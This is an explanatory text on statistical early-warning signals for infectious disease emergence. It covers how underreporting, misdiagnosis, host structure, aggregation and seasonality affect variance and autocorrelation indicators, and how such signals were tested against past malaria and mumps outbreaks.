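The formulas for variance and autocorrelation apply to counts of every infected person, but a health department learns about only some of them. The *reporting probability*, ρ, is the chance that a case appears in the data. If ρ is low but steady, the warning signals weaken without disappearing. If ρ changes, it can create a false warning when R is constant or hide a real one when R is rising.

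### Seeing one case in ten

Suppose each infected person appears in the data with probability ρ, independently of the others. The variance of the number seen has two parts. The real swings in case numbers contribute ρ² times their true variance, and chance in which cases get reported contributes ρ(1 − ρ) times the true mean. Adding the two and dividing by the observed mean gives

observed index of dispersion = 1 + ρ(D − 1)

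where D is the true index of dispersion. Chance in this week's reporting is unrelated to chance in next week's, so it adds to the variance without making the weeks more alike. It therefore multiplies the autocorrelation by

ρD/(ρD + 1 − ρ)

The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of a disease that lasts a week on average. Each cell shows the change as R rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Share of cases seen | Index of dispersion | One-week autocorrelation |
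|---|---|---|
| All | 2 to 10 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.5 to 5.5 | 0.40 to 0.82 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| 1% | 1.01 to 1.09 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

As the reporting probability ρ falls, the reports look increasingly like independent random events, which have a dispersion of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0. A cluster is visible only if at least two of its cases are reported, and at ρ = 0.1 the chance that both cases in a given pair are reported is one in a hundred.

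At 10% reporting, the rise in dispersion shrinks from 8 to 0.8, but the rise in autocorrelation grows from 0.30 to 0.37 because underreporting reduces the early autocorrelation more than the late one.

Underreporting is a bigger problem when the analyst wants to estimate how close the threshold is. With complete data, a dispersion of 1.9 would imply an R of 0.47, but here the true R is 0.9. An analyst who knows the reporting rate ρ can correct for this, but a wrong value of ρ biases the estimate. An analyst who assumed 10% reporting when the true rate was 5% would estimate R at 0.82 instead of 0.9.

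### Current cases and new cases

As noted earlier, the variance of new cases over a short period mostly follows their mean, so it can behave differently from the variance of current cases. While few people are infected, the number of new cases in a short time Δt varies by chance around β × Δt × current cases, so

variance of new cases ≈ mean of new cases + (βΔt)² × variance of current cases

Only the second term carries the extra variation caused by slowing down, and it is small when Δt is short.

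Counts of current cases and counts of new cases can give opposite signals. Southall and colleagues simulated a five-day infection among 10,000 people and counted new cases daily. As R0 fell from 5 towards 1, the variance of current cases rose, as the theory of slowing down predicts, but the variance of new cases fell because there were fewer new cases on average. According to the model's equations, between R0 = 5 and R0 = 1.1 the long-run variance of current cases rises from 2,000 to about 9,100, while the average number of new cases drops from 1,600 a day to about 180.

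When R rises towards 1 from below, both variances rise, and either one distinguished emerging simulations from stable ones almost perfectly. Autocorrelation, which does not simply follow the mean, showed no distinct trend before emergence in either kind of data. One likely reason is that the 50-day windows Southall and colleagues used were too short. At R0 = 0.9, a deviation in their model takes about a month to shrink to 37% of its size, so each window covered less than twice that time.

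One proposed remedy is to average the daily counts over 30 days, treat the result as an estimate of the underlying infection rate, and track the variance of that estimate. In simulations, this variance rose before both emergence and elimination. However, the method misjudged the early variance when R0 changed quickly, and the simulations assumed that every case was reported.

### Weekly or monthly totals

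Summing daily counts over longer periods averages out some of the random day-to-day variation, but it can hide an outbreak that begins and ends within one period. O'Dea and Drake's formulas give the exact autocorrelation between consecutive totals when reporting is complete. The table again shows the change as R rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Average length of infection | Weekly totals | Four-weekly totals |
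|---|---|---|
| Two days | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| One week | 0.33 to 0.84 | 0.23 to 0.75 |
| Four weeks | 0.18 to 0.68 | 0.33 to 0.84 |

For a two-day infection at R = 0.5, reporting cases as four-week totals removes nearly all the autocorrelation, because most chains of transmission end before the next total begins. Some autocorrelation returns near the threshold, where chains last longer.

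With a four-week infection, by contrast, each week contains so few of a chain's cases that chance dominates the count, and underreporting makes this worse. If 5% of cases were reported and R were 0.9, the autocorrelation would be 0.10 between weekly totals and 0.28 between four-weekly totals. However, ten years of data would provide only 130 four-weekly totals, compared with 520 weekly ones.

The length of the reporting period also matters in real data. Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, looked at measles reports from California in the years before an outbreak. Switching from weekly to two-weekly or four-weekly totals changed both the size of the variance and its trend.

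### Which indicators survived poor reporting

Brett and colleagues then tested ten indicators on simulated reports from a population of a million, with about one imported case a week. In half the simulations R rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years, and in the other half there was no transmission. They varied ρ from 1 to 1/256, used infections lasting 7 or 30 days, and added up the reports by week or by month. They ran 1,000 simulations of each kind for every combination.

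They also clumped the reporting errors, as when a clinic reports nothing for weeks and then sends a large batch. In the most clumped setting, a week with ten real cases and a ρ of 10% would produce no reports 95.5% of the time. The remaining weeks would average about 22 reports, more than twice the true number.

- *The mean and variance* had AUCs close to 1 unless errors were heavily clumped. Even then they stayed above 0.85 with weekly totals, but they did poorly with monthly ones.
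- *Autocorrelation* did well when reporting periods were at least as long as the infection and errors were only slightly clumped. For a week-long infection with weekly reports, its AUC fell from 1.00 with full reporting to 0.83 when ρ was about 5%. It did worst for month-long infections reported weekly.
- *The index of dispersion* worked down to a ρ of about 5% unless errors were heavily clumped.
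- *The coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis* were unreliable. They separated the two groups almost perfectly when weekly reporting was sparse and errors were only slightly clumped, but failed in many other settings.

Brett and colleagues could only speculate about why autocorrelation performed poorly when infections lasted a month and cases were reported weekly. O'Dea and Drake's formulas support the explanation above, that a short reporting period includes too few cases from each chain of transmission.

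The index of dispersion did best when reporting errors were moderately clumped. Clumped errors grow with the number of cases, so they amplify the effect of a rising R on the index, but they also amplify the effect of rising imports. For example, with a week-long infection, R = 0.5, half of cases reported and moderate clumping, doubling imports from one to two a week would raise the dispersion of weekly reports from about 3.9 to 4.9. With complete reporting, the dispersion would not change. A rising dispersion is therefore much weaker evidence of rising transmission when reporting errors are clumped.

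Brett and colleagues concluded that imperfect data do not prevent the use of early warning signals. Their simulations support this for reporting that is poor but steady. Imports and ρ never changed, so a rising mean could only come from a rising R. The simulated records were also long, at 20 years. Results were similar when R stayed at 0.5 in the stable simulations and started at 0.5 in the rising ones. Brett and colleagues acknowledged that the mean and variance might perform worse if import rates were uncertain.

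### When another disease looks the same

Reports can miss cases, but they can also include people who never had the disease. Rubella causes a fever and rash much like measles, and no test tells them apart perfectly. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (Arnold and Ferrari, 2025) simulated measles in a population of 500,000 with birth and death rates like Ghana's. In 100 simulations, vaccination fell to between 60% and 80% and R rose to 1, while in another 100, vaccination stayed above 92% and R stayed below 1.

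They added other rash illnesses at one or seven times the average rate of measles. These came either at a steady average rate or in outbreaks like those of rubella. They tested every suspected case, and the tests ranged from 80% to 100% accurate for both infected and uninfected people. The table shows how far the AUC was from 0.5, so 0 is no better than guessing and 0.5 is perfect.

| Test and other illnesses | Mean | Variance | Autocorrelation |
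|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% accurate, steady, equal to measles | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 90% accurate, steady, seven times measles | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 90% accurate, outbreaks, equal to measles | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 90% accurate, outbreaks, seven times measles | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Among 100 patients with measles and 700 with other illnesses, a 90% accurate test correctly identifies 90 measles cases and wrongly labels 70 of the other patients as having measles. False positives that arrive steadily raise the average count without creating a trend, but if they arrive in rubella outbreaks, the counts swing widely and stay high for months, much as they would if measles were approaching the threshold.

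Even the perfect test gave modest results, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.7. Arnold and Ferrari also tested alarms, which went off when an indicator stayed unusually high for several months in a row. They scored each alarm by averaging the share of emerging simulations in which it went off and the share of stable ones in which it didn't. For variance, this score fell from 0.71 with the perfect test to 0.52 in the worst case, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The alarms would probably do worse in a real system, because Arnold and Ferrari chose each alarm rule to fit the same simulations they scored it on.

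Whether a cheap test is good enough therefore depends on the country. Arnold and Ferrari cite estimates that rubella is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau, while measles is 20 times as common as rubella in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A less accurate test could ruin the signal in Guinea-Bissau but do little harm in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

More testing doesn't solve this, because it finds true and false positives in the same proportion. Arnold, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and population level uncertainty interact*, varied the share of suspected cases tested from 10% to 100%, though their aim was to detect outbreaks already under way. When other illnesses were steady, tests that were 85% or 90% accurate did about as well as a perfect one. When rubella outbreaks made other illnesses at least four times as common as measles, the imperfect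 tests scored 80% or less, against about 93% for a perfect test, and extra testing sometimes made the results worse. (The score averages the share of outbreaks detected and the share of alerts that were right.)

Each simulation in that study kept the share tested constant. If a health department steadily expanded testing, reports would rise even with R unchanged.

### When the reporting probability changes

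O'Dea and Drake simulated a week-long infection over ten years, with one imported case a week and a steady change in R, ρ or both. The table gives the values their formulas predict at the start and end.

| What changes | Average weekly reports | Index of dispersion | One-week autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, with ρ at 0.5 | 1 to 5 | 1.4 to 5.4 | 0.22 to 0.76 |
| ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, with R at 0.9 | 1 to 5 | 1.9 to 5.4 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
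| Both rise | 0.2 to 5 | 1.1 to 5.4 | 0.06 to 0.76 |
| R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1 throughout | 1.4 to 1.9 | 0.22 to 0.44 |

In the second row, better reporting alone produces a false alarm, because the mean, dispersion and autocorrelation all rise while R stays constant. In the last row, R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but worsening reporting exactly cancels the rise in the mean and leaves only a slight rise in dispersion. An analyst who watched only the number of reported cases would miss the change in R.

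Brett and colleagues found that the mean and variance performed best with imperfect data, while O'Dea and Drake called both poor indicators. The two studies seem to disagree because Brett and colleagues kept ρ constant within each simulation, whereas O'Dea and Drake examined what happens when it changes.

Reporting can change for many reasons. Doctors may recognise a disease more readily as it becomes common, which would exaggerate a real signal. Cuts to contact tracing could both hide cases and let infected people spread the disease for longer. Disclosure of AI incidents could shift in similar ways. Reporting delays make ρ appear to drop in the latest weeks, when a warning is most needed, because some recent cases have yet to be reported. Reporting can also stop altogether, as when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped mumps from its weekly report in 2002 after a period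 of few cases. Large outbreaks followed in 2006.

When an epidemic is growing, missing cases and delays add to each other's effects. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, found that these effects partly cancel out when an epidemic is declining. Case data therefore give much weaker support for deciding when to start control measures than for deciding when to relax them.

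### What a correction can repair

O'Dea and Drake looked for statistics that don't depend on ρ and found two. The first, the *normalized second factorial moment*, measures how often two reports fall in the same week compared with how often they would by chance. If x is the number of reports in a week, the statistic is the average of x(x − 1) divided by the square of the average of x. Underreporting multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ρ², so ρ cancels. In the scenarios above, the statistic rises from 1.43 to 1.87 whenever R rises, and stays at 1.87 when only reporting improves.

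The second is the *decay time*, which measures how quickly autocorrelation falls as the gap between weeks grows. Underreporting reduces the one-week and two-week autocorrelations by the same factor, so their ratio is unaffected. In the first example, with 10% of cases seen and R at 0.9, they would be 0.48 and 0.43, and dividing the second by the first recovers the true one-week value of 0.90. At R = 0.5 they would be only 0.11 and 0.07. In five years of weekly counts, chance alone typically shifts an autocorrelation by about 0.06, so the ratio would mean very little. (Brett and colleagues calculated decay time from a single autocorrelation, which loses this advantage.)

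O'Dea and Drake tested only the first statistic in their simulations, because the second is harder to estimate. Readings from a single record were far too noisy to use, but with averages over 1,000 records, a cutoff of 1.5 reliably separated the first half of the ten years from the second. The averages behaved similarly when import rates and infection lengths differed between records.

Few diseases have 1,000 parallel records. The United Kingdom published daily COVID-19 counts for 315 local areas, and Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025) describe these data as unusually detailed in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*. Averaging 315 independent records would cut the noise about 18-fold, but neighbouring areas share outbreaks, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

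The pair statistic also has the weakness, which follows from O'Dea and Drake's formulas, that it depends on imports, whereas the dispersion does not when reporting is complete. If imports halved while R stayed at 0.5, the pair statistic would rise from 1.43 to 1.85, almost exactly as if R had risen to 0.9. Travel restrictions could therefore cause a false alarm.

The statistic is also sensitive to duplicate reports. O'Dea and Drake's main model allows each case at most one report, but they also give formulas for a model in which reports can outnumber cases. Under those formulas, the statistic would rise only from about 1.95 to 1.99 as R goes from 0.5 to 0.9, even with almost no clumping. Duplicates create pairs that have nothing to do with transmission, and these matter most when real pairs are rare. The decay time avoids both weaknesses, so in theory it is the better choice wherever there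 is enough data to estimate it.

Both statistics have limits. O'Dea and Drake warn that ρ must stay nearly constant within each window, and that confusing two diseases, such as measles and rubella, could make the method fail.

Data from outside the health system might help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* simulated people who report their infections, people who don't, and social-media posts about the disease. Variance and autocorrelation worked best when calculated from reported infections and predicted little when calculated from posts. The test was harsh because R reached 1 in about two weeks, which is shorter than the average reported infection.

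A simpler safeguard is to compare several records of the same disease. Some systems record suspected and laboratory-confirmed cases separately, and Brett and colleagues suggest comparing the indicators from the two. If an indicator rises only among suspected cases, a change in what doctors report becomes a more likely explanation.

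## Do the signals survive many hosts, places and seasons?

The formulas so far treat a population as one group in which anyone can infect anyone. Real diseases pass between age groups, towns and sometimes species, and many spread faster at certain times of year. Critical slowing down still occurs in such populations, but it can be obvious in one series of counts and almost invisible in another.

### One slow direction

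Suppose a disease infects two kinds of host, A and B, and each infection lasts a week on average. A case in A causes 0.9 new cases in A and 0.05 in B. A case in B causes 0.2 new cases in B and 0.05 in A. If a and b are the excess numbers of infected hosts above the usual level, they change each week at the rates

da/dt = −0.1a + 0.05b

db/dt = 0.05a − 0.8b

Most disturbances change their mix of hosts as they fade, but two mixes, the *eigenvectors*, keep the same proportions. One has about 14 excess cases in A for each one in B and shrinks at 0.096 per week. The other is almost entirely in B and shrinks at 0.80 per week. The eigenvalues are these rates with a minus sign. Every disturbance combines the two mixes, so after a few weeks only the slow one is left.

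With several groups, R is the factor by which cases multiply per generation once they have settled into the slow mix, and here it is 0.90. As R approaches 1, the slow eigenvalue approaches zero while the other stays near −0.8. Even with a hundred groups, usually only one eigenvalue approaches zero, because one reaching zero is enough to make the disease-free state unstable.

The table shows what happens if transmission within A increases and everything else stays the same. Each host gets one import a fortnight.

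| | R = 0.51 | R = 0.90 | R = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of dispersion, host A | 2.0 | 10.3 | 99 |
| Index of dispersion, host B | 1.3 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| One-week autocorrelation, host A | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| One-week autocorrelation, host B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.89 |

An analyst who counted only cases in host B would see almost no change until R was very close to 1. Most cases in B come from B's own imports, whose chains end quickly, and these cases hide the few that come from A.

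*Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* proposes tracking how much of the total variation lies along a single direction, so an analyst with both series doesn't need to know in advance which host matters. In this example, that share rises from 71% at R = 0.51 to 98% at R = 0.90.

### Infected or susceptible people?

O'Dea and colleagues studied the same problem in the SIR model, where an analyst could in principle count either infected or susceptible people. They simulated a city of ten million people, where infections lasted 22 days and lifetimes averaged 50 years.

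At R0 = 0.9, an excess of infected people shrinks to 37% of its size in about 23 weeks. An excess of susceptible people takes about 50 years to shrink as much, because it fades only as people die and others are born. This recovery time hardly depends on R0, so fluctuations in the number of susceptible people provide almost no information about the threshold.

This complicates the usual explanation that the dominant eigenvalue, the one closest to zero, approaches zero at the threshold. Without imports, the dominant eigenvalue in this city would reflect births and deaths until R0 reached about 0.999, so an analyst who looked for the slowest rate in the system would be measuring the human lifespan. O'Dea and colleagues therefore distinguish the dominant eigenvalue from the *informative eigenvalue*, which reaches zero at the threshold.

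The source of the random disturbances also matters, because a count shows the slowing only if they push the system along the informative direction and the count responds to that push. O'Dea and colleagues calculated which disturbances would let each count give a nearly correct distance to the threshold. A wide range would work for the count of infected people, including the ordinary chance in who infects whom. The range for susceptible people was smaller, and much of it was impossible because it required disturbances to the two groups to be more than perfectly correlated.

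Simulations of 20 years of weekly counts agreed with this. Below the threshold, infected counts gave reasonable estimates of the distance to the threshold, but susceptible counts did not. Above it, both worked because the two counts rise and fall together in cycles.

O'Dea and colleagues recommend a record much longer than the time a disturbance takes to fade, with intervals between observations much shorter than that time. At R0 = 0.9, counting infected people every four weeks still gave some estimates, but four-weekly case reports gave none. To measure a change in the distance to the threshold, they used two 20-year windows, but few health departments have 40 years of consistent data.

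### People and mosquitoes

Malaria needs two hosts, since people infect mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect people. O'Regan, Lillie and Drake (2015), in *Leading indicators of mosquito-borne disease elimination*, used a standard model in which

R0 = k²pqm/(δμ)

Here k is the number of bites per mosquito per day, p is the chance that a bite passes the infection to a person, q is the chance that a bite passes it to a mosquito, and m is the number of mosquitoes per person. Infected people recover at rate μ and mosquitoes die at rate δ. The biting rate k is squared because each full cycle of transmission needs two bites.

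For malaria, they assume that a person stays infected for 100 days and a mosquito lives for ten. With these values, their equations imply that an excess of infections takes about seven months to shrink to 37% of its initial size at R0 = 0.5 and about three years at R0 = 0.9. Ten years of data near the threshold would therefore contain only about three such recovery periods.

Dispersion is a better warning signal when measured in infected people than in infected mosquitoes. If R0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because there are more mosquitoes, the index of dispersion rises from about 3 to 21 for infected people, but only from 1.2 to 2.4 for infected mosquitoes. Weekly autocorrelation in the number of infected people is less useful, because long infections already keep it at 0.98 when R0 is 0.5.

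O'Regan and colleagues tested the signals on malaria approaching elimination rather than emergence. Autocorrelation worked well when control measures reduced biting or mosquito numbers, but less well when they shortened human infections or mosquito lives, possibly because those measures also change the second eigenvalue. This suggests that the signals may depend on what is changing R as well as on how close R is to 1.

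### Five models of returning measles

Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, tested whether the signals survive in populations more realistic than a two-host model. They simulated a measles-like disease in five models, each with about a million people and an R0 of about 10, so R stays below 1 if more than about 90% of people are immune. Vaccine uptake among newborns fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years. They ran each model 100 times and assumed that every case was reported.

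| Model | Who infects whom | R at the start | Years until R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Anyone can infect anyone | 0.79 | 15.6 |
| Seasonal | The same, with more spread in school terms | 0.78 | 14.2 |
| Age groups | Contact rates from a British survey, plus school terms | 0.75 | 12.3 |
| Mplex | A network of households, schools and community contacts, based on Italian data | 0.81 | 13.6 |
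| FRED | Simulated residents of the Pittsburgh area, who meet at home, school or work | 0.89 | 9.6 |

Newborn uptake fell below 90% within a year and a half, but R took another eight to fourteen years to reach 1, because most people had been born when uptake was higher. (The dates are estimates from fitting a simpler model to the simulated cases. For the uniform model, where the true date is known, the estimate was off by less than four months.)

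All five models showed slowing down, with the correlation between case counts a month apart rising before the threshold. The correlation never reached 1, the value the simplest theory predicts. Brett and colleagues attribute the shortfall to immunity building up during outbreaks and to how fast R was rising.

They then compared each indicator one year before the threshold with its values in the five years before uptake began to fall:

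- *The mean and variance* had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model.
- *Autocorrelation and the index of dispersion* had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.81.
- *The coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis* rose in some models and fell in others, so they were no use as general warnings.

The signals were therefore real but modest. If the readings followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm with an AUC of 0.8 and 5% false positives would catch only about a third of the populations that were a year from the threshold. Southall and colleagues also noted that variance and autocorrelation became useful in this study only in the last two years. A health department that waited for them would miss most of the decline, which vaccination records would have shown from the first year.

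As in the earlier simulations of poor reporting, the mean may have done well partly because reporting and imports hardly changed.

### Adding places together

In all five models, every newborn had the same chance of being vaccinated. In reality, families who refuse vaccines tend to live near each other and mix, so R can approach 1 in one community while it stays low elsewhere. Brett and colleagues left this clustering for later work.

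National totals can hide such a community. Suppose a country has many separate towns, each with one imported case every two weeks and infections that last a week. R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one town and stays at 0.5 in the others.

| Counts analysed | Index of dispersion | One-week autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| The one town | 2 to 10 | 0.61 to 0.90 |
| Total for 10 towns | 2 to 4.9 | 0.61 to 0.83 |
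| Total for 100 towns | 2 to 2.4 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

Part of the signal survives when the counts from ten towns are added together, because the town near the threshold has much larger swings than the others. Adding together the counts from 100 towns nearly removes it. The rise of 0.06 in autocorrelation is no larger than the error chance typically produces in five years of weekly counts.

Analysing every town separately with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms among the 99 unchanged towns, alongside the real one. A reasonable compromise is to combine data from places that probably have similar values of R, such as districts with similar vaccine uptake.

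The same problem affects *spatial detrending*, a method from *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination*. It removes the trend from each place's counts by subtracting the average over many places, which assumes that the places are alike. Southall and colleagues applied it to whooping cough in American states, which differ from one another. In Mississippi, the variance had a Kendall's τ of at least 0.75 with spatial detrending but about 0.25 with a Gaussian filter, so the strength of the apparent warning depended on the method.

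Another option is to use the differences between places instead of averaging over them. Robinson and Donovan (2025), in *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*, note that signals using spatial information should in principle outperform those calculated from an average. Ghadami, O'Dea and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions in metapopulations with multivariate spectral similarity*, measured how similar the rhythms of infection are in different places. If infection travels between the places, the same slow direction increasingly dominates the fluctuations in all of them near the threshold, so their rhythms should become more alike.

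In their simulations of two linked places approaching elimination, this similarity rose as predicted but then fell right next to the threshold, where their approximation broke down. An analyst could mistake that fall for movement away from the threshold. The method is also no use when the places are unconnected, as in the example above.

### Seasons

A seasonal disease can have an R above 1 for part of every year without being able to sustain itself. Suppose infections last two weeks and R averages 0.9 but swings between about 0.3 and 1.5 over the year. An outbreak that starts at the beginning of the favourable half-year grows about 28-fold in six months, then shrinks about 380-fold in the next six. Growth outweighs shrinkage over the full year only if the yearly average of R is above 1, so a seasonal surge is not evidence that a population has crossed the threshold for sustained spread.

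Miller, O'Dea and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*, tested whether seasonal swings hide the signals. They simulated weekly cases in a population of 200,000. Average R0 stayed at 0.56 for ten years, then rose to 1 over the next five. They ran 250 simulations at each of 50 strengths of seasonality. At the strongest, R0 initially swung between zero and about 1.1.

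Without seasonality, the mean and the variance-based indicators had AUCs above 0.85. The strongest seasonality lowered the AUC of the mean by only 0.05 and that of the variance by 0.07. The windows covered several years, which probably averaged out much of the seasonal swing. Results were similar when transmission followed school terms instead of a smooth curve.

Miller and colleagues also tried two indicators based on *wavelets*, which break a series into fast and slow cycles and show how strong each is at a given time:

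- *Wavelet filtering* measures the variance within a chosen range of cycle lengths. It was among the best indicators, and strong seasonality lowered its AUC by only 0.02. They chose the range by testing many on their simulations, so it may do less well on new data.
- *Wavelet reddening* measures whether slow cycles are becoming more important than fast ones. Its AUC fell from 0.72 without seasons to 0.35 with the strongest, which is worse than guessing. A strong yearly cycle probably hides any shift towards slower ones.

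Removing the seasonal pattern before calculating the indicators often made them worse. Below the threshold, cases come in scattered small outbreaks with no regular yearly pattern to remove. Subtracting the count from 52 weeks earlier, for example, creates a false dip a year after each outbreak.

The simulations varied only transmission by season. Imports can be seasonal too, and Miller and colleagues did not test that.

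### Growing swings with no threshold nearby

When several groups interact, the warning signs can also appear when R is not approaching 1. Suppose infected patients arrive at a hospital at random, each infects d nurses on average, and nurses infect nobody. Every chain ends by the second generation, so the disease cannot sustain itself however large d is. If all infections last a week, both eigenvalues stay at −1 per week.

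When d rises from 1 to 5, the index of dispersion for the number of infected nurses rises from 1.5 to 3.5, and the one-week autocorrelation of that number rises from 0.49 to 0.63. Recovery also seems to slow. After one extra patient arrives, the excess number of people infected takes about four weeks to fall to 0.37 when d is 5, compared with two weeks when d is 1. When d is 5, the excess climbs to 2.2 before it falls.

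Fluctuations can grow for a while as if a threshold were near, although stability hasn't changed. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) calls this a *pseudo-bifurcation*, and it can happen when groups influence each other unequally. *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases* measures the tendency by *reactivity*, the fastest rate at which a small disturbance can initially grow. According to *Conditions for transient epidemics of waterborne disease in spatially explicit systems*, such growth could produce a temporary epidemic wave even when R0 is below 1.

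Looker and colleagues extended the theory to epidemics in progress, where the numbers of susceptible and infected people keep changing. They showed that variance can grow because chance infections and recoveries add to it, because the eigenvalues amplify it, or because the changing balance between susceptible and infected people shifts variation from one group to the other.

They applied this to the SIR model with 14-day infections. With an R0 of 4 and 40% of people susceptible at the start, the variance in the number infected peaked twice. The smaller, later peak came when fluctuations should have been shrinking, judging by the eigenvalues alone. With an R0 of 0.84 and 10% of people infected at the start, the variance rose at first even though the outbreak was dying out and R0 never changed.

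For someone watching for R to reach 1, growth of this kind is a false alarm. Looker and colleagues hope to use it to anticipate infection waves, which is plausible but unproven. They calculated variance across thousands of simulated epidemics on the same day, but a health department has only one epidemic. Averaging over time is a poor substitute when conditions are changing, as they acknowledge, though records from similar places might help. The theory also failed to match simulations of the R0 = 4 epidemic in a population of 1,000, where chance delayed many outbreaks.

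The interaction between susceptible and infected people matters less before a disease emerges, because in the SIR equations the effect of extra susceptible people on new infections is proportional to the number already infected. When cases are rare, that effect is almost zero. Unequal transmission between groups, as in the hospital, can make the signals misleading even when cases are rare.

An investigator could not detect the error from chain sizes either. With d = 5, the average chain has six cases, and the formula 1 − 1/(average chain size) gives an R of 0.83. The investigator would need to know who infected whom to see that no nurse passed the disease on.

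## Did warnings appear before past outbreaks?

Researchers have found the predicted signals in records from before several real outbreaks, including malaria in Kenya and mumps in England. It is harder to say whether those signals would have worked as warnings, because the researchers already knew that an outbreak had followed.

A fair test on past data has to meet four conditions:

- *An independent date.* The analyst needs evidence of when R passed 1 that doesn't come from the counts under test. Otherwise, a signal that appeared after the crossing but before the surge will look like an early warning.
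- *Only earlier data.* Each reading can use only the reports that a health department would have had at the time.
- *Comparison records.* The analyst also has to apply the method to populations where R stayed below 1, to see how often it gives a false alarm.
- *Settings fixed in advance.* The analyst has to choose the indicators, window and alarm level before seeing how well they work. With ten indicators and several possible windows, something will often rise by chance.

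None of the tests on human diseases described below meets all four.

### Malaria on Kenyan tea plantations

Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, used monthly malaria cases from two fairly isolated tea plantations, where a company hospital confirmed infections from blood smears. The drug chloroquine kept malaria under control there until the parasites became resistant to it. They looked for warning signals in the 137 months from December 1981, when chloroquine still worked fully, to April 1993, when cases rose to about two and a half times the previous monthly record.

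The site suits the theory well. Resistance spread gradually, few people moved in, and the number of people entitled to treatment stayed constant, so reporting probably changed little.

They calculated ten indicators in a 40-month moving window and measured each trend with Kendall's τ. To see how easily chance could produce such trends, they shuffled the months 10,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled records with a trend at least as strong as the real one. The table gives six of the ten results. *Autocovariance* is roughly the variance multiplied by the autocorrelation.

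| Indicator | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Autocovariance | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| Decay time | 0.74 | 0.033 |
| Variance | 0.79 | 0.039 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.71 | 0.063 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.74 | 0.064 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.157 |

Nine of the ten indicators rose. Harris and colleagues also recalculated the p-values for each month, using only the data up to that month. The p-values for autocorrelation and decay time fell sharply two years before the spike. The p-value for autocovariance dropped below 0.05 fifteen months before the spike, and the p-value for variance did so four months before. The month-to-month change in variance gave a signal more than five years ahead, but it lasted only a few months.

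The main problem is that Harris and colleagues treated the spike as the moment when R passed 1, although cases can surge long after R does so. If R passed 1 in early 1991, for example, only the short-lived signal came before it. They repeated the analysis with other end dates, but they had no independent evidence of which date was right.

Shuffling is also too weak a test. It removes every link between one month's cases and the next, but malaria with a constant R would still have such links because infections last for months, so its indicators would drift more than those of a shuffled record. A p-value of 0.03 means that the trend would be unusual if each month's cases were independent, but it doesn't show that the trend would be unusual if R were constant. Even among the shuffled records, about one in six had a mean that rose as steadily as the real one.

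The 40-month window was also short for malaria. In the model described earlier, recovery takes about three years at R0 = 0.9, so the window covers only about one recovery. Harris and colleagues tested ten related indicators every month for eight years and acknowledged that future work should correct for testing several indicators at once.

### How a search for outbreaks can create warnings

Researchers studied Kericho because malaria came back there. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why choosing records this way is risky.

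A signal might appear before 90% of outbreaks and still be a poor warning, if it also appears often when no outbreak follows. A Californian criminal case from the 1960s raised a similar problem. A mathematician testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower court convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. In a city of millions, innocent people might also match, so a match alone doesn't make guilt likely.

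Studying only records that end in a transition can also create a false warning signal. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that tend to die out if they fall below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching, but 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. Just before collapse, these populations were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than the simulated populations in general. A stable population usually collapses only after an unlucky run of losses. During that run, successive counts are similar and far from the average, which raises both indicators.

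The same thing can happen with a disease. If R stays at 0.9, about one chain of transmission in 60 still reaches 100 cases. An analyst who searches old records for outbreaks will find those chains, and if each record ends partway up the rise, variance and autocorrelation will tend to increase even though R never changed. The follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), makes the same point about any large chance deviation, whether or not the system enters a new state.

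The malaria resurgence in Kericho is unlikely to have happened by chance, because there is separate evidence that resistance was spreading. But one record can't show how often the same indicators rise when malaria stays under control. To find out, researchers could choose records without regard to whether an outbreak followed, or run an experiment with several populations and report the results for all of them.

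### Mumps in England

Brett and Rohani came closer to a fair test because they fixed their method on simulated data and included places that had no large outbreak. They combined eight indicators into one measure of risk:

D = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁θ₁ + … + w₈θ₈)))

Each θ is an indicator, such as the mean or the autocorrelation, and each w is a weight. D lies between 0 and 1, and an alarm goes off when D exceeds a set level.

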